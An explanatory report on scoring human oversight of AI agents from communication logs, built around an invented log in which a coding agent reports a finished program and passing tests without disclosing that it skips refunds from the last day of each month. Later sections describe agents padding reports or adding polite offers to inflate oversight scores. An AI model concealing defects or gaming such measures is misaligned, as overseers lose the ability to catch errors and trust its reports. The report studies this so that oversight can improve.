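# Measuring the quality of human oversight of AI agents from their communication

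## Human oversight of AI agents and what a measure of it must predict

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files, and sending messages. Human oversight of an agent is the work of noticing and correcting its errors, and the overseer is the person responsible for that work. The overseer is often the user, who wants the task done and has to supervise it at the same time. Oversight is effective when the overseer finds and corrects the agent's errors, and an overseer can be active or feel careful without doing so.

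Overseers leave a record of messages, questions, approvals and interruptions. Team researchers have long scored such records by tracking who speaks, who volunteers information and how quickly one party responds to another. Anyone who holds the logs could compute the same scores for an overseer and an agent with little effort and without disturbing the work. It is harder to establish whether a good score would mean good oversight.

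### The overseer's work and the record of it

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about supervising coding agents and found at least four forms of oversight. Twelve of the developers worked at the authors' own company. Developers configure the agent before the first prompt (a priori control), plan the work with it (co-planning), watch it run (real-time monitoring) and inspect what it produced (post hoc review). Earlier research had mostly described real-time monitoring and post hoc review.

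Broken down into single acts, the work leaves a record of very uneven quality.

| What the overseer does | What the log contains | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the task and the agent's permissions | The prompt and the settings | Whether a short prompt was careless or just efficient |
| Answers the agent's questions | Question, reply, and the time between them | How much thought went into the reply |
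| Approves an action | A click and its time | Whether the overseer read the request |
| Interrupts | A stop command, sometimes with a reason | The moments that called for a stop and got none |
| Checks the result | Files opened, tests run, corrections requested | Reading and reasoning that involve no click |

The gaps in the right-hand column matter. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they accepted its output without properly evaluating it. One participant said that even a long exchange can be mindless if the person only types "yes", "no" and requests to fix what didn't work. Silence is just as ambiguous, since a person who types nothing for ten minutes may be reading the code closely or may have left the room.

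Approvals are probably the least informative entries. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how agents' repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers can also rely too much on test runs, which look more like real checking. Some of those whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which fails when the agent's work contains a silent defect, an error that the available checks do not reveal.

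### Why outcomes alone are a poor guide

Judging overseers by how the agent's work turns out is slow when serious errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in every 500 tasks, and an overseer handles ten tasks a day. The first such error will take about fifty working days to appear. After that one error, an overseer who catches only half of all serious errors has an even chance of a perfect record. It would take about two years to see ten errors, which is enough to distinguish with some confidence between that overseer and a colleague who catches nine in ten. By then the agent will probably be running on a different model.

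Real cases are less regular than this arithmetic. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) notes that situations outside a system's normal range tend to be rare and often arise from subtle, unforeseen interactions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that a single completed run can show that a task is feasible while revealing little about tail risk, the risk of rare and severe failures.

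Outcomes also arrive late. A coding mistake can reach a live product unnoticed and cause damage long after the overseer approved it. A good outcome may also be luck, because if the agent happened to make no error, the result is fine however little attention the overseer paid. Good work can also end in a bad outcome. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a technical report for the US Army, give the example of a resuscitation team that works effectively but loses a patient who was too ill to save. They conclude that no single outcome should decide whether teamwork was good.

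A process measure is appealing because it scores how people worked instead of how things turned out, so every session yields a score, including those in which nothing went wrong. The National Academies observed a trend towards measuring teamwork unobtrusively and in nearly real time, mostly from communication data, which most teams produce anyway. Researchers have used the flow of communication (who contacts whom, and when) more than its content. The National Academies' list of gaps in the field includes the ability to interpret patterns of interaction between people and AI as signs of the team's condition.

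Lawmakers also have reason to want a measure. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This includes detecting anomalies, staying alert to over-reliance, overriding outputs and stopping the system. The article contains no method for measuring whether a particular person's oversight works. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

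An inspector could easily verify that a stop button exists, but Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable.

### Interactive team cognition

The case for scoring communication rests on interactive team cognition, a theory that Nancy Cooke and colleagues proposed in 2013. According to the abstract of *Team Cognition as Interaction*, team cognition "resides in team interactions". The older view is that a team's cognition consists of what its members know and how that knowledge is spread among them. Researchers who hold this view study shared mental models, which are the members' mental pictures of the task, and measure them by questioning each member and combining the answers.

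Huang and colleagues list three premises. The first is that team cognition is an activity, not a property or a product. The second is that researchers should therefore study and measure it at the level of the team, because adding up the cognition of individual members will not recover it. The third is that it cannot be separated from its context. If these premises are right, communication is a large part of the team's thinking, and a transcript is direct evidence of that thinking.

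This difference affects how one would measure situation awareness, a person's or team's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. In an established technique, the researcher freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and quizzes each participant. Huang and colleagues object that team members need different knowledge at different times, and often need only to know where to find it. In a method closer to the theory, the researcher leaves the simulation running, introduces a disruption called a "roadblock", and looks at who passes information to whom. The team can overcome the roadblock only if the right people tell each other the right things.

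Another reason the theory suits teams that include machines is that the members' roles differ too much for anyone to expect them to share one picture of the task. It is also doubtful that a questionnaire would work on an AI system, whereas a log records messages in the same form whether a person or a machine sent them.

The theory applies less well to oversight. A score for the pair measures their joint performance, but the person is responsible for catching errors. An agent that sends frequent, well-timed updates could raise the joint score with no help from its overseer. Some of the most valuable checking, such as reading the agent's code line by line, also happens outside the conversation. Someone who fully accepts the theory could therefore still doubt that a transcript of messages captures enough of the activity to judge it.

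### Team performance and errors caught

A criterion is the independent outcome that a measure is supposed to predict. In studies of teams, it has usually been team performance. The National Academies name quality of performance and completion time as the traditional outcome measures, and Mitchell and colleagues find that success in AI agent development likewise largely means speed, accuracy and throughput. For oversight, the criterion must be whether people catch errors and stop bad actions.

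A developer and an agent can work together excellently even when the developer's oversight fails. For example, a developer might ask an agent to speed up a program that totals customer refunds. The agent asks which database to use and gets an answer in seconds. It reports its progress without prompting, the tests pass, and the developer accepts the work within twenty minutes. But the new program leaves out every refund issued on the last day of a month.

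Good oversight can conflict with fast, smooth completion. Stopping an agent to question a step takes time, and if the step was sound, the interruption has no visible benefit. A score tuned to predict fast, smooth completion might therefore penalize the interruptions that oversight depends on.

Part of the trouble is that the field set out to study teamwork. Huang and colleagues define human-autonomy teaming as at least one human and one agent working interdependently towards a common goal, and they describe technology that can increasingly serve as a full team member "rather than a device to supervise or control". An overseer cannot assume that the goal is shared. Oversight is needed because the agent may have misread the goal or may be pursuing it by unacceptable means.

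Results on team performance still give a reason to try a measure on overseers, though they cannot show that it works for them. When team members depend on each other, an uncaught error often lowers performance, and some team experiments deliberately disrupt the work to see whether the team recovers.

An overseer who rejects everything catches every error, so the criterion needs two figures: the share of the agent's errors that the overseer corrects, and the share of its sound actions that the overseer needlessly blocks. Correcting an error requires more than noticing it. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish surface-level checking, task-relevant evaluation, detecting the defect and successfully resolving it, and only an overseer who reaches the last of these counts as effective here.

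Computing the first figure also requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers usually plant errors on purpose, known as seeded errors. In a controlled study with 36 participants, Dissanayake and colleagues had a coding agent deliver correct code, code with a silent defect, or code whose defect made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a failure was visible, but often missed the silent defects while remaining confident. A measure that predicts who will respond to a failed check may therefore be useless for predicting who will find a silent defect. Finding silent defects is the more demanding and more important criterion, since a visible failure already prompts most people to look.

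### Four tests for a measure

A measure of oversight has to predict the criterion. To test a measure, a researcher could give forty overseers the same task with the same seeded errors, score their logs without looking at the results, and then check whether those with higher scores corrected more errors without blocking more sound work. Interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the number of messages, a natural candidate, would probably be a weak measure. They concluded that the amount of interaction is not, by itself, evidence of effective oversight.

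A measure of oversight also has to improve on predictions made from simpler measures. Experienced programmers, for example, may reply to an agent faster than beginners do and also catch more of its errors. Reply speed would then predict errors caught, but it would add nothing for someone who already knew how many years each overseer had been programming. A fair test compares predictions made from the simple measures alone with predictions that also use the new score, for overseers whose results were not used to build either set of predictions. Elaborate scores need this test most, because they can turn out to be indirect counts of messages or minutes.

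The measure must also hold in new settings. When developers review code, a long pause before an approval might be a sign of careful reading. But one person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked, and in that case the same pause would be a sign of inattention. According to interactive team cognition, a team's thinking cannot be separated from its context. If that is right, a threshold that works for a coding agent may not work for one that books travel or answers customers, or for the next version of the same agent.

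Last, the measure has to remain valid when people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Suppose an employer finds that good overseers ask their agents more questions, and starts paying a bonus for questions. Overseers can earn it by typing "are you sure?" before every approval, which raises the number of questions without raising the number of errors caught. This is gaming, or raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Agents can face the same pressure, because developers can train them on records of their interactions with people. A measure might pass every other test in a laboratory, where the score has no consequences, and fail this one within weeks of a company adopting it.

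## Counting turns and volunteered information

The simplest scores count messages by who sent each one, whether anyone had asked for it, and who sent the next. This section illustrates the arithmetic with an invented log, which expands the earlier example of the developer whose agent sped up a refund program but left out the last day of each month. The developer is the overseer, and the log begins just after they set the task.

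| No. | Time (min:s) | Sender | Content | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | Overseer | Says that reading refunds one at a time is probably the slow step | Push |
| 2 | 0:15 | Overseer | Says that the totals exclude cancelled refunds | Push |
| 3 | 0:40 | Agent | Asks which database to read | Pull |
| 4 | 0:46 | Overseer | Names the reporting database | Answer |
| 5 | 1:05 | Overseer | Says that this database updates every night | Push |
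| 6 | 6:30 | Agent | Reports that the new program is finished and all tests pass | Push |
| 7 | 7:10 | Overseer | Asks how long it takes to run | Pull |
| 8 | 7:14 | Agent | Gives the time: 40 seconds, down from 11 minutes | Answer |
| 9 | 8:00 | Overseer | Tells the agent to show amounts in euros, not cents | Correction |
| 10 | 8:20 | Overseer | Says that the finance team opens the report at nine | Push |
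| 11 | 10:05 | Overseer | Asks whether the new totals match the old ones | Pull |
| 12 | 10:12 | Agent | Confirms that they match on the test data | Answer |
| 13 | 10:50 | Overseer | Says that a backup of the old program exists | Push |
| 14 | 11:30 | Agent | Asks permission to replace the old program | Pull |
| 15 | 11:34 | Overseer | Agrees | Approval |

Pushing means sending information nobody asked for, and pulling means asking for information. A request for permission also counts as a pull here because it asks for a decision. An answer replies to a pull, an approval permits an action, and a correction tells the other party to change something.

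The faulty date range was already in the program when the agent sent message 6, and the agent never mentioned it. Message 12 is accurate because the test data contain no refunds from the last day of a month. The overseer asked a sensible question, got a true answer, and approved a program with the error still in it. Coders can label only messages that exist, so none of the codes marks the omission.

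### Turn shares and who follows whom

The overseer sent 10 of the 15 messages, or 67%, and the agent sent 33%. A transition table adds information about their order by counting who sent the next message after each one.

| | Overseer sends the next message | Agent sends the next message |
|---|---|---|
| After a message from the overseer | 4 | 5 |
| After a message from the agent | 5 | 0 |

Dividing each row by its total converts the counts into probabilities. The agent sent the next message after 56% of the overseer's messages, compared with about 36% if the same messages had come in random order. The overseer always sent the next message after the agent's, so the agent never added to a report before the overseer replied.

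In a human team, the order in which people speak can show whether the right people are responding to each other. In *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review for the US Army, Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019) give the example of a leader who asks a rifleman to confirm a target, but the radio operator speaks next, about something else. They also describe a nurse who interrupts another nurse and a doctor because the patient is allergic to the drug they are discussing. An overseer's most useful message may likewise be one that breaks the usual pattern.

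With only two parties, the table adds little to the shares. Each switch from overseer to agent requires a switch back before the next one can happen, so the only substantial addition is how often someone sends several messages in a row. Even in large groups, the shares seem to account for most of what can be predicted about turn-taking. *The complementary importance of static structure and temporal dynamics in teamwork communication* (2018) analyzed about 1.6 million contributions to 38 open online collaborations and found that about three-quarters of the predictability of turn-taking came from how often each person took part.

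The software also affects each side's share of turns. Many chat programs make the user and the agent alternate, which pushes both shares towards 50% however carefully the user is checking. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a system where a person and an agent share a workspace and either can act or send a message at any time. They also tested the same agent in a version that forced the two to alternate. Differences in turn patterns between the two versions would reflect the software as well as the people.

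Message counts also miss direct work. In the version without forced turns, users spent 21% to 32% of their actions working on the task, such as editing the document, instead of communicating with the agent. An overseer who fixes a line of code directly may therefore look less active in a message count than one who complains about it.

### How evenly the parties share the initiative

Measuring each participant's share of messages gives a one-word reply the same weight as a new instruction. Shao and colleagues therefore count only messages in which the sender takes the initiative, by directing how to do the task or trying to establish a shared understanding of it. They include concrete questions and new information, but not simple answers, repetitions or requests for clarification.

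Their score, initiative entropy, measures how evenly the parties divide these messages. With N parties, and with pᵢ as party i's share of all the initiative-taking messages, the formula is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log_N(pᵢ)

The logarithm to base N keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every party took the initiative equally often. Shao and colleagues set the score to 0 if any party took no initiative. This rule doesn't affect the score for a pair, but in a team of three where two members share the initiative equally and the third takes none, it lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.

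In the refund log, pushes, pulls and corrections take the initiative, while answers and approvals do not. That gives the overseer eight such messages and the agent three:

H = −(8/11 × log₂ 8/11 + 3/11 × log₂ 3/11) ≈ 0.85

The overseer took the initiative almost three times as often as the agent, so a score of 0.85 can sound more balanced than the exchange was. It would be the same if the agent had taken the initiative eight times and the overseer three. Entropy measures how evenly the initiative is split but doesn't show which party took it more often, which is a serious drawback when one party is responsible for supervising the other.

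In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent analyzing birth rates during the COVID-19 pandemic took the initiative five times and the user only replied, which gives a score of 0. A session in which the user gave every instruction and the agent only obeyed would also score 0. The user in the example made an important decision by telling the agent to delete rows containing non-numeric values, but this didn't count as taking the initiative because the agent had asked what to do.

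Balance was not clearly associated with satisfaction either. Shao and colleagues collected 150 sessions from 99 people working with an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Travel planning had the highest average entropy (0.88) and a satisfaction score of 3.78 out of 5. Data analysis had lower entropy (0.74) but higher satisfaction (4.06). Writing a review of related research had the lowest entropy (0.63) and the lowest satisfaction (3.06). Three tasks are too few to establish a relationship, and satisfaction is a different criterion from errors caught.

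### The anticipation ratio

Initiative entropy puts questions and volunteered information in the same category. The anticipation ratio separates them, and it comes from work on military teams by Daniel Serfaty, Elliot Entin and colleagues. Serfaty and Kleinman (1990), in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, proposed that teams change how they coordinate as their workload grows. At low workloads, members coordinate explicitly, supplying information when someone requests it. At higher workloads, they move towards implicit coordination, anticipating what their teammates need and sending it without being asked.

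The ratio is meant to detect implicit coordination. *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995), a thesis on US Navy teams, draws on a 1994 report by Entin, Serfaty and Deckert. The thesis defines the ratio for a team member X as the number of transfers to X divided by the number of requests X makes. A transfer here is a message that nobody requested, or a push. A ratio above 1 supposedly means that the team is anticipating X's needs, perhaps because its members share an understanding of the task and of each other's jobs.

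The refund log contains six pushes and four pulls, so the pair's ratio is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Under the usual interpretation, the agent and overseer anticipate each other's needs. Calculating the ratio separately for each direction gives a different impression, and so does comparing the log with a hypothetical one in which the agent sent five pushes and the overseer sent one.

| | Refund log | Same log with the numbers of pushes swapped |
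|---|---|---|
| Towards the overseer (agent's pushes ÷ overseer's pulls) | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 |
| Towards the agent (overseer's pushes ÷ agent's pulls) | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Both directions pooled | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 |

The pooled ratio is 1.5 in both logs, although the human supplied nearly all of the volunteered information in the refund log and the agent did in the swapped log. For oversight, the important information is what the agent volunteers to the overseer, who needs to learn what the agent has done. A pooled ratio can look good just because a conscientious person keeps briefing an agent that discloses very little.

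Sperry's data contain a real case of this problem. Twelve five-person teams worked through simulated air-defense scenarios while observers tallied their requests and transfers. Sperry compared the four teams rated highest for performance with the three rated lowest. The better teams had a somewhat higher pooled ratio (1.97 against 1.65, p = 0.099) but a much lower ratio for information sent to the team's leader (1.69 against 3.42, p = 0.027).

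The better teams' leaders requested information more often, about 0.51 times per minute compared with 0.23 in the weaker teams, and each request lowered the ratio. They were not short of volunteered information. Sperry suggests that these leaders knew which details they needed to understand the situation. The evidence is thin, since the comparison involves seven teams and more than fifty communication variables, some of which would differ by chance. Still, the explanation is plausible and applies directly to overseers. If the overseer in the refund log had asked eight more questions, the ratio in that direction would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, even if one of those questions had exposed the missing refunds.

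Another problem is that the ratio divides by zero when an overseer asks nothing. The navy researchers also used a proportion, pushes ÷ (pushes + pulls), which avoids this. But it gives the maximum score of 1 to an overseer who receives a single push and never asks a question.

Definitions of the ratio also vary. In *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication*, Butchibabu and colleagues (2016) describe it as total communications divided by requests, which gives 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 for the refund log. They also say that a value above 1 means more pushing than pulling. That does not follow from this version, because the total includes requests and the ratio can therefore never fall below 1. Counting answers as transfers would give 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. Readers comparing ratios from different studies therefore have to check what each study counted.

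The content of pushed information may matter more than the amount. Butchibabu and colleagues had 13 four-person teams find and deliver colored blocks in a simulated building. On the harder tasks, the five fastest teams had higher anticipation ratios than the five slowest. The researchers also divided pushes into information about the team's next goals and updates about the present situation, such as a player's location. On the task with the most complicated sequence, the fastest teams sent more information about goals than the slowest, but the difference was not significant at the study's corrected threshold (p = 0.039, threshold 0.017). The drone-crew experiments address whether pushing predicts performance in teams with a machine member.

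Neither category is quite right for an overseer. The most valuable push is a reason to look more closely, such as an assumption the agent made or a case it did not test. If message 6 had mentioned that the new program skips the last day of each month, the overseer would almost certainly have caught the error, but the message would still have counted as one push and every score calculated so far would have stayed the same.

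### When messages cost the sender nothing

The usual interpretation of these scores depends partly on the fact that talking takes up the speaker's time and some of the listener's attention. A sailor's unprompted report of a contact to the leader therefore suggests that the sailor judged it worth making. On Mindworks, a podcast that Serfaty hosts, one guest recalled good teams whose members spoke only about the important parts of a situation and talked less than members of poor teams.

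A language model can write a page in seconds, and a developer can instruct it to report after every step. Most of the effort then falls on the person who reads the reports. A high anticipation ratio towards the overseer may mean only that someone configured the agent to report often.

Suppose the agent had expanded message 6 into a report of six facts: which function it rewrote, how it now fetches the data, which index it added, which file it updated, how many tests it ran, and that they passed. Coders who label each fact separately would count six pushes instead of one. The ratio towards the overseer would rise from 0.5 to 3, and initiative entropy from 0.85 to exactly 1, because each party would have eight initiative-taking messages. A seventh fact, disclosing the missing day, would raise the ratio only from 3 to 3.5, a fifth of the increase from the padding, even though the overseer needed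 that disclosure.

Polite phrases can have a similar effect. In Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent's answer counts as taking the initiative if it ends with an offer of further help, such as adjusting the itinerary. If the agent in the refund log had added such offers to messages 8 and 12, entropy would have risen to 0.96, even though the offers would have added no new information about the program.

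The agent's design can change the score even more. In tests with simulated users, Shao and colleagues added a step in which the model first chose whether to send a message, act or wait. For the GPT-4o travel planner, average entropy more than doubled, from 0.42 to 0.90, while the quality of the completed plans rose only from 0.64 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase in entropy came from a change in the agent's instructions, whereas in a human team a change that large would suggest that the members had learned to work together differently.

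Unprompted reports still have value. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the 150 sessions with real users, including agents that worked without telling the user what they were doing. They also listed inadequate summaries of completed actions as a failure, but in a simple count of unprompted reports, those summaries would count in the agent's favor.

### Coding the messages

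These figures depend on how coders divide and label the record. The easiest unit to count is the message, but people often spread one thought over several short messages, while agents put many thoughts into one message. If coders merge consecutive messages from the same sender into a single turn, the refund log has six turns for the overseer and five for the agent, and the overseer's share falls from 67% to 55%. If they counted words, the agent would probably have a much larger share than the overseer. Coding each statement separately makes long messages easier to interpret but also gives them more weight, so it is sensible to report the number of messages too.

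Labels can matter just as much. Message 14 arguably asks for permission, not information, and so should not count as a pull. Removing it raises the pooled anticipation ratio from 1.5 to 2, and the ratio towards the agent from 2.5 to 5. Short logs often contain only a few pulls, so one disputed label can change the result substantially.

Researchers check labels by having two people code the same messages independently. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and is unrelated to the coordination score that also goes by the name kappa:

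Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each decide that 70 of 100 messages take the initiative. They would agree on about 58 messages by chance alone. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Butchibabu and colleagues reached 0.89, but their participants built short messages from menus, which left little room for interpretation. Free text is harder to classify. Shao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, to decide which messages took the initiative, and compared its decisions with two people's on 60 cases. The model's kappa with each person averaged 0.425, roughly the level in the example, where the coders disagree on about one message in four.

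Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for all three coders together, was lower, at 0.310. This suggests that the two people agreed with each other less than they agreed with the model. If so, much of the difficulty comes from how initiative is defined, and a more capable model would not remove it.

Part of the trouble is probably that the prompt Shao and colleagues printed gives the model one message to judge, without the conversation before it. An instruction to delete some rows, read on its own, looks like initiative, but under their rules it does not count as initiative if the agent has just asked what to do with those rows. Likewise, a push and an answer may have identical wording and differ only in whether someone had asked.

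Automatic coding is attractive because human coding is slow. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 30 minutes of work for each minute of communication. They also describe an automatic system from 2003 that labeled team transcripts only 10% to 20% less well than people did. Language models make it practical to code thousands of sessions, but someone still has to check a sample from the same kind of work.

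That check should report agreement separately for each code and each sender. Approvals are easy to recognize and may be very common, so they can produce high overall agreement even if coders cannot reliably tell an agent's volunteered disclosure from its answer to a question.

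## Measuring coordination lag and repeated patterns

Coordination lag is the time between an event or message that calls for a response and the response itself. Message counts don't measure this delay. The overseer in the refund log would have the same entropy and anticipation ratio if every reply had taken an hour.

### Three lags in the refund log

| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
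| Question to answer | 0:40, the agent asks which database to read | 0:46, the overseer names it | 6 seconds |
| Request to approval | 11:30, the agent asks permission to replace the old program | 11:34, the overseer agrees | 4 seconds |
| Error to intervention | Some time before 6:30, the agent writes a program that skips the last day of each month | Never | More than 5 minutes |

A script could compute the answer lag and the approval lag for thousands of sessions, because messages mark the start and end of both. No message marks the start of the intervention lag, so to measure it, someone has to know that the program was wrong and when it became wrong. Counting from the agent's report at 6:30, the error had gone uncorrected for 304 seconds when the overseer approved it, but a reader with only the log would not know there was a delay to measure.

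Identifying when this lag ends also takes judgment. At 8:00, 90 seconds after the report, the overseer corrected the agent by asking for euros instead of cents. A script that treated the next correction as the response to the error would record a lag of 90 seconds, although that correction had nothing to do with the missing refunds.

Researchers get around the problem by causing failures themselves. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, studied crews flying a simulated drone with a pilot whom the crew believed to be an autonomous agent. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter, so the researchers could introduce failures at known times. They recorded 39 signals every second, covering messages, controls and the aircraft, and measured how long after a failure the pattern of activity began to change, changed most, and settled again.

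These times correlated consistently with how efficiently the crews photographed their targets, but less consistently with whether they overcame the failure, perhaps because a crew can react quickly and still do the wrong thing. A measure of an overseer's lag should therefore run until the error is gone, not just until activity picks up.

Errors that nobody corrects have no lag to measure, and leaving them out of the average can rank a worse overseer above a better one. Suppose one overseer corrects two of ten seeded errors, each after 20 seconds, and another corrects eight of ten, each after 60 seconds. The first has the shorter average lag despite missing eight errors. A safer measure is the share of errors corrected before a deadline, such as when the agent's change goes live. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a study ends,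 can also include the missed errors.

### What a short approval lag can mean

Four seconds is long enough to read the agent's request but not the program. The log has a gap of 105 seconds before message 11, so the overseer may have already read the program and been waiting for the request. In that case the quick approval is a sign of fluency, but someone who approves every request on sight would also take about four seconds.

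A short lag is more informative when the overseer hasn't seen the material before. If an agent first shows a 300-line change in its approval request, and the overseer approves it four seconds later, they can't have read the change. A long lag doesn't prove that they did. Experiments that compare how long people spend on the defects they catch and the ones they miss are a better guide to how strongly a long lag indicates careful review.

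Lags also depend on the software. In *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield* (Cooke and Myers, 2009), drone crews used a chat system in which each person pressed a key to open a message. The lag from sending to opening averaged about 7 seconds for pilots, 12 for navigators and 13 for photographers. The average across roles fell from 14 seconds in the first mission to 9 in the fourth. When the workload rose, pilots opened messages sooner and the others took longer, but this difference was only marginally significant. A fair comparison of overseers would therefore need people with similar jobs, workloads and experience.

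*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) appears to describe the same experiment. It reports an average lag of 10.5 seconds for text and zero for voice, since a listener hears the words as the speaker says them. Shorter lags were associated with better team performance. But crews got faster at opening messages and better at the task over the same four missions, so practice could explain at least part of the relationship.

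Recording when a person opens a message is useful for oversight too. Suppose an overseer comes back from a meeting, opens a request that has been waiting for 40 minutes, and approves it four seconds later. The total lag looks like long deliberation unless the log also records when the overseer opened the request. An agent's reply times are of little use for judging the overseer. The agent in the refund log answered questions in 4 and 7 seconds, which mostly reflects the speed of the model and the tools it had to run.

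### The coordination score

A single lag covers one message and one response. Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke (2010), in *Team coordination dynamics*, wanted to capture how a whole team's coordination fluctuates from moment to moment. Their three-person crews flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground, and each target called for the same sequence:

- **Information (I):** the navigator tells the pilot about the target.
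- **Negotiation (N):** the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed.
- **Feedback (F):** the photographer tells the others whether the photo is good.

The coordination score, κ, is a ratio of the gaps between these times. The formula appears to be the following, though anyone comparing results with published values should check it against the 2010 paper:

κ = (F − I) ÷ (F − N)

Suppose the information comes at 20 seconds, the negotiation at 80 and the feedback at 100:

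κ = (100 − 20) ÷ (100 − 80) = 80 ÷ 20 = 4

Now multiply every time by ten, so that the events come at 200, 800 and 1,000 seconds:

κ = (1,000 − 200) ÷ (1,000 − 800) = 800 ÷ 200 = 4

The crew took ten times as long and got the same score because κ measures proportion and order, not speed. The formula can be rearranged as κ = 1 + (N − I) ÷ (F − N), so a score of 4 means that the gap before the negotiation was three times as long as the gap after it. Leaving out speed is a serious omission when measuring oversight, because someone who takes ten minutes instead of one to stop an agent from deleting records has done a much worse job, whatever the proportions.

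The order of events determines the range in which the score falls.

| Event in the middle | Range of κ | Example (seconds) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Above 1 | I = 20, N = 80, F = 100 | 4 |
| Information | Between 0 and 1 | N = 20, I = 80, F = 100 | 0.25 |
| Feedback | Below 0 | I = 20, F = 80, N = 100 | −3 |

The score shows only which event came in the middle, so a sequence and its exact reverse get the same score. If the feedback came at 20 seconds, the negotiation at 40 and the information at 100, κ would be −80 ÷ −20, which is again 4. Anyone using the score needs to check the order separately.

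Scores also become unstable when feedback follows negotiation quickly. With information at 20 seconds, negotiation at 80 and feedback at 82, κ is 31. If the feedback comes one second earlier, κ is 61, and if it comes in the same second as the negotiation, the formula divides by zero.

A software delay can change κ even when people behave the same way. In the first example, adding ten seconds to each gap turns 60 and 20 seconds into 70 and 30, which lowers κ from 4 to 3.3. This may help explain why text crews scored significantly lower than voice crews in the experiment that Cooke and colleagues describe. They caution that the voice crews coordinated differently, but not necessarily better.

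Researchers compute one κ score per target and study how the scores change from one target to the next. They rarely treat a high or low κ as good in itself. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* (Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues, 2017) compares these changes to balancing a rod on the palm of a hand. Over short periods the score tends to keep drifting in one direction, and over longer periods it tends to return. In the 2010 study, crews with more stable coordination overcame more of the roadblocks the researchers introduced.

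To use the score for an overseer and an agent, one would first have to decide which messages count. In the refund log, one could treat the overseer's opening message (0 seconds) as information, the answer about the database (46 seconds) as negotiation and the agent's report (390 seconds) as feedback. This gives 390 ÷ 344, or 1.13. A coder who thinks the important information was that the database updates every night (65 seconds) would get 325 ÷ 344, or 0.94, and would conclude that negotiation came before information. The drone task avoids most of this ambiguity because every target calls for the same three exchanges, and Cooke and Myers gave their observers a checklist for timing each one.

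The drone task also yields many scores, since a 40-minute mission has at least eleven targets. The refund task yields only one, which is too few to study stability. Even a longer record may not suit the 2010 analysis, which *A Typology for the Application of Team Coordination Dynamics* (Gorman and Wiltshire, 2022) places among methods that assume a team's pattern stays fixed during the period observed. The paper argues that real teams mostly keep changing their patterns. Work with an agent is likely to violate the assumption, since an overseer might spend ten minutes planning, leave the agent alone for an hour and then review the result.

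### Recurrence analysis by hand

Recurrence analysis looks for any sequence of events that happens more than once, without requiring a fixed sequence. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) applied joint recurrence analysis, a version for several parties, to the times at which drone crews sent messages. The same steps work on the first ten minutes of the refund log.

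Each party's messages can be converted into a yes/no series, with a 1 for each minute in which the party sent at least one message and a 0 for every other minute. Combining the two series puts the pair in one of four states each minute: both wrote (B), only the overseer wrote (O), only the agent wrote (A), or both were silent (S).

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
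| Overseer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State | B | O | S | S | S | S | A | B | O | S |

The table has already lost information because its entries record only that somebody wrote, even though the first minute contains four messages and the seventh contains one.

A recurrence plot shows repeated states by placing a dot wherever the state in one minute matches the state in a later minute. The plot below leaves out the rows for minutes 7, 8 and 9 because they match no later minute.

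| Earlier minute | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (B) | | | | | | | ● | | |
| 2 (O) | | | | | | | | ● | |
| 3 (S) | | | ● | ● | ● | | | | ● |
| 4 (S) | | | | ● | ● | | | | ● |
| 5 (S) | | | | | ● | | | | ● |
| 6 (S) | | | | | | | | | ● |

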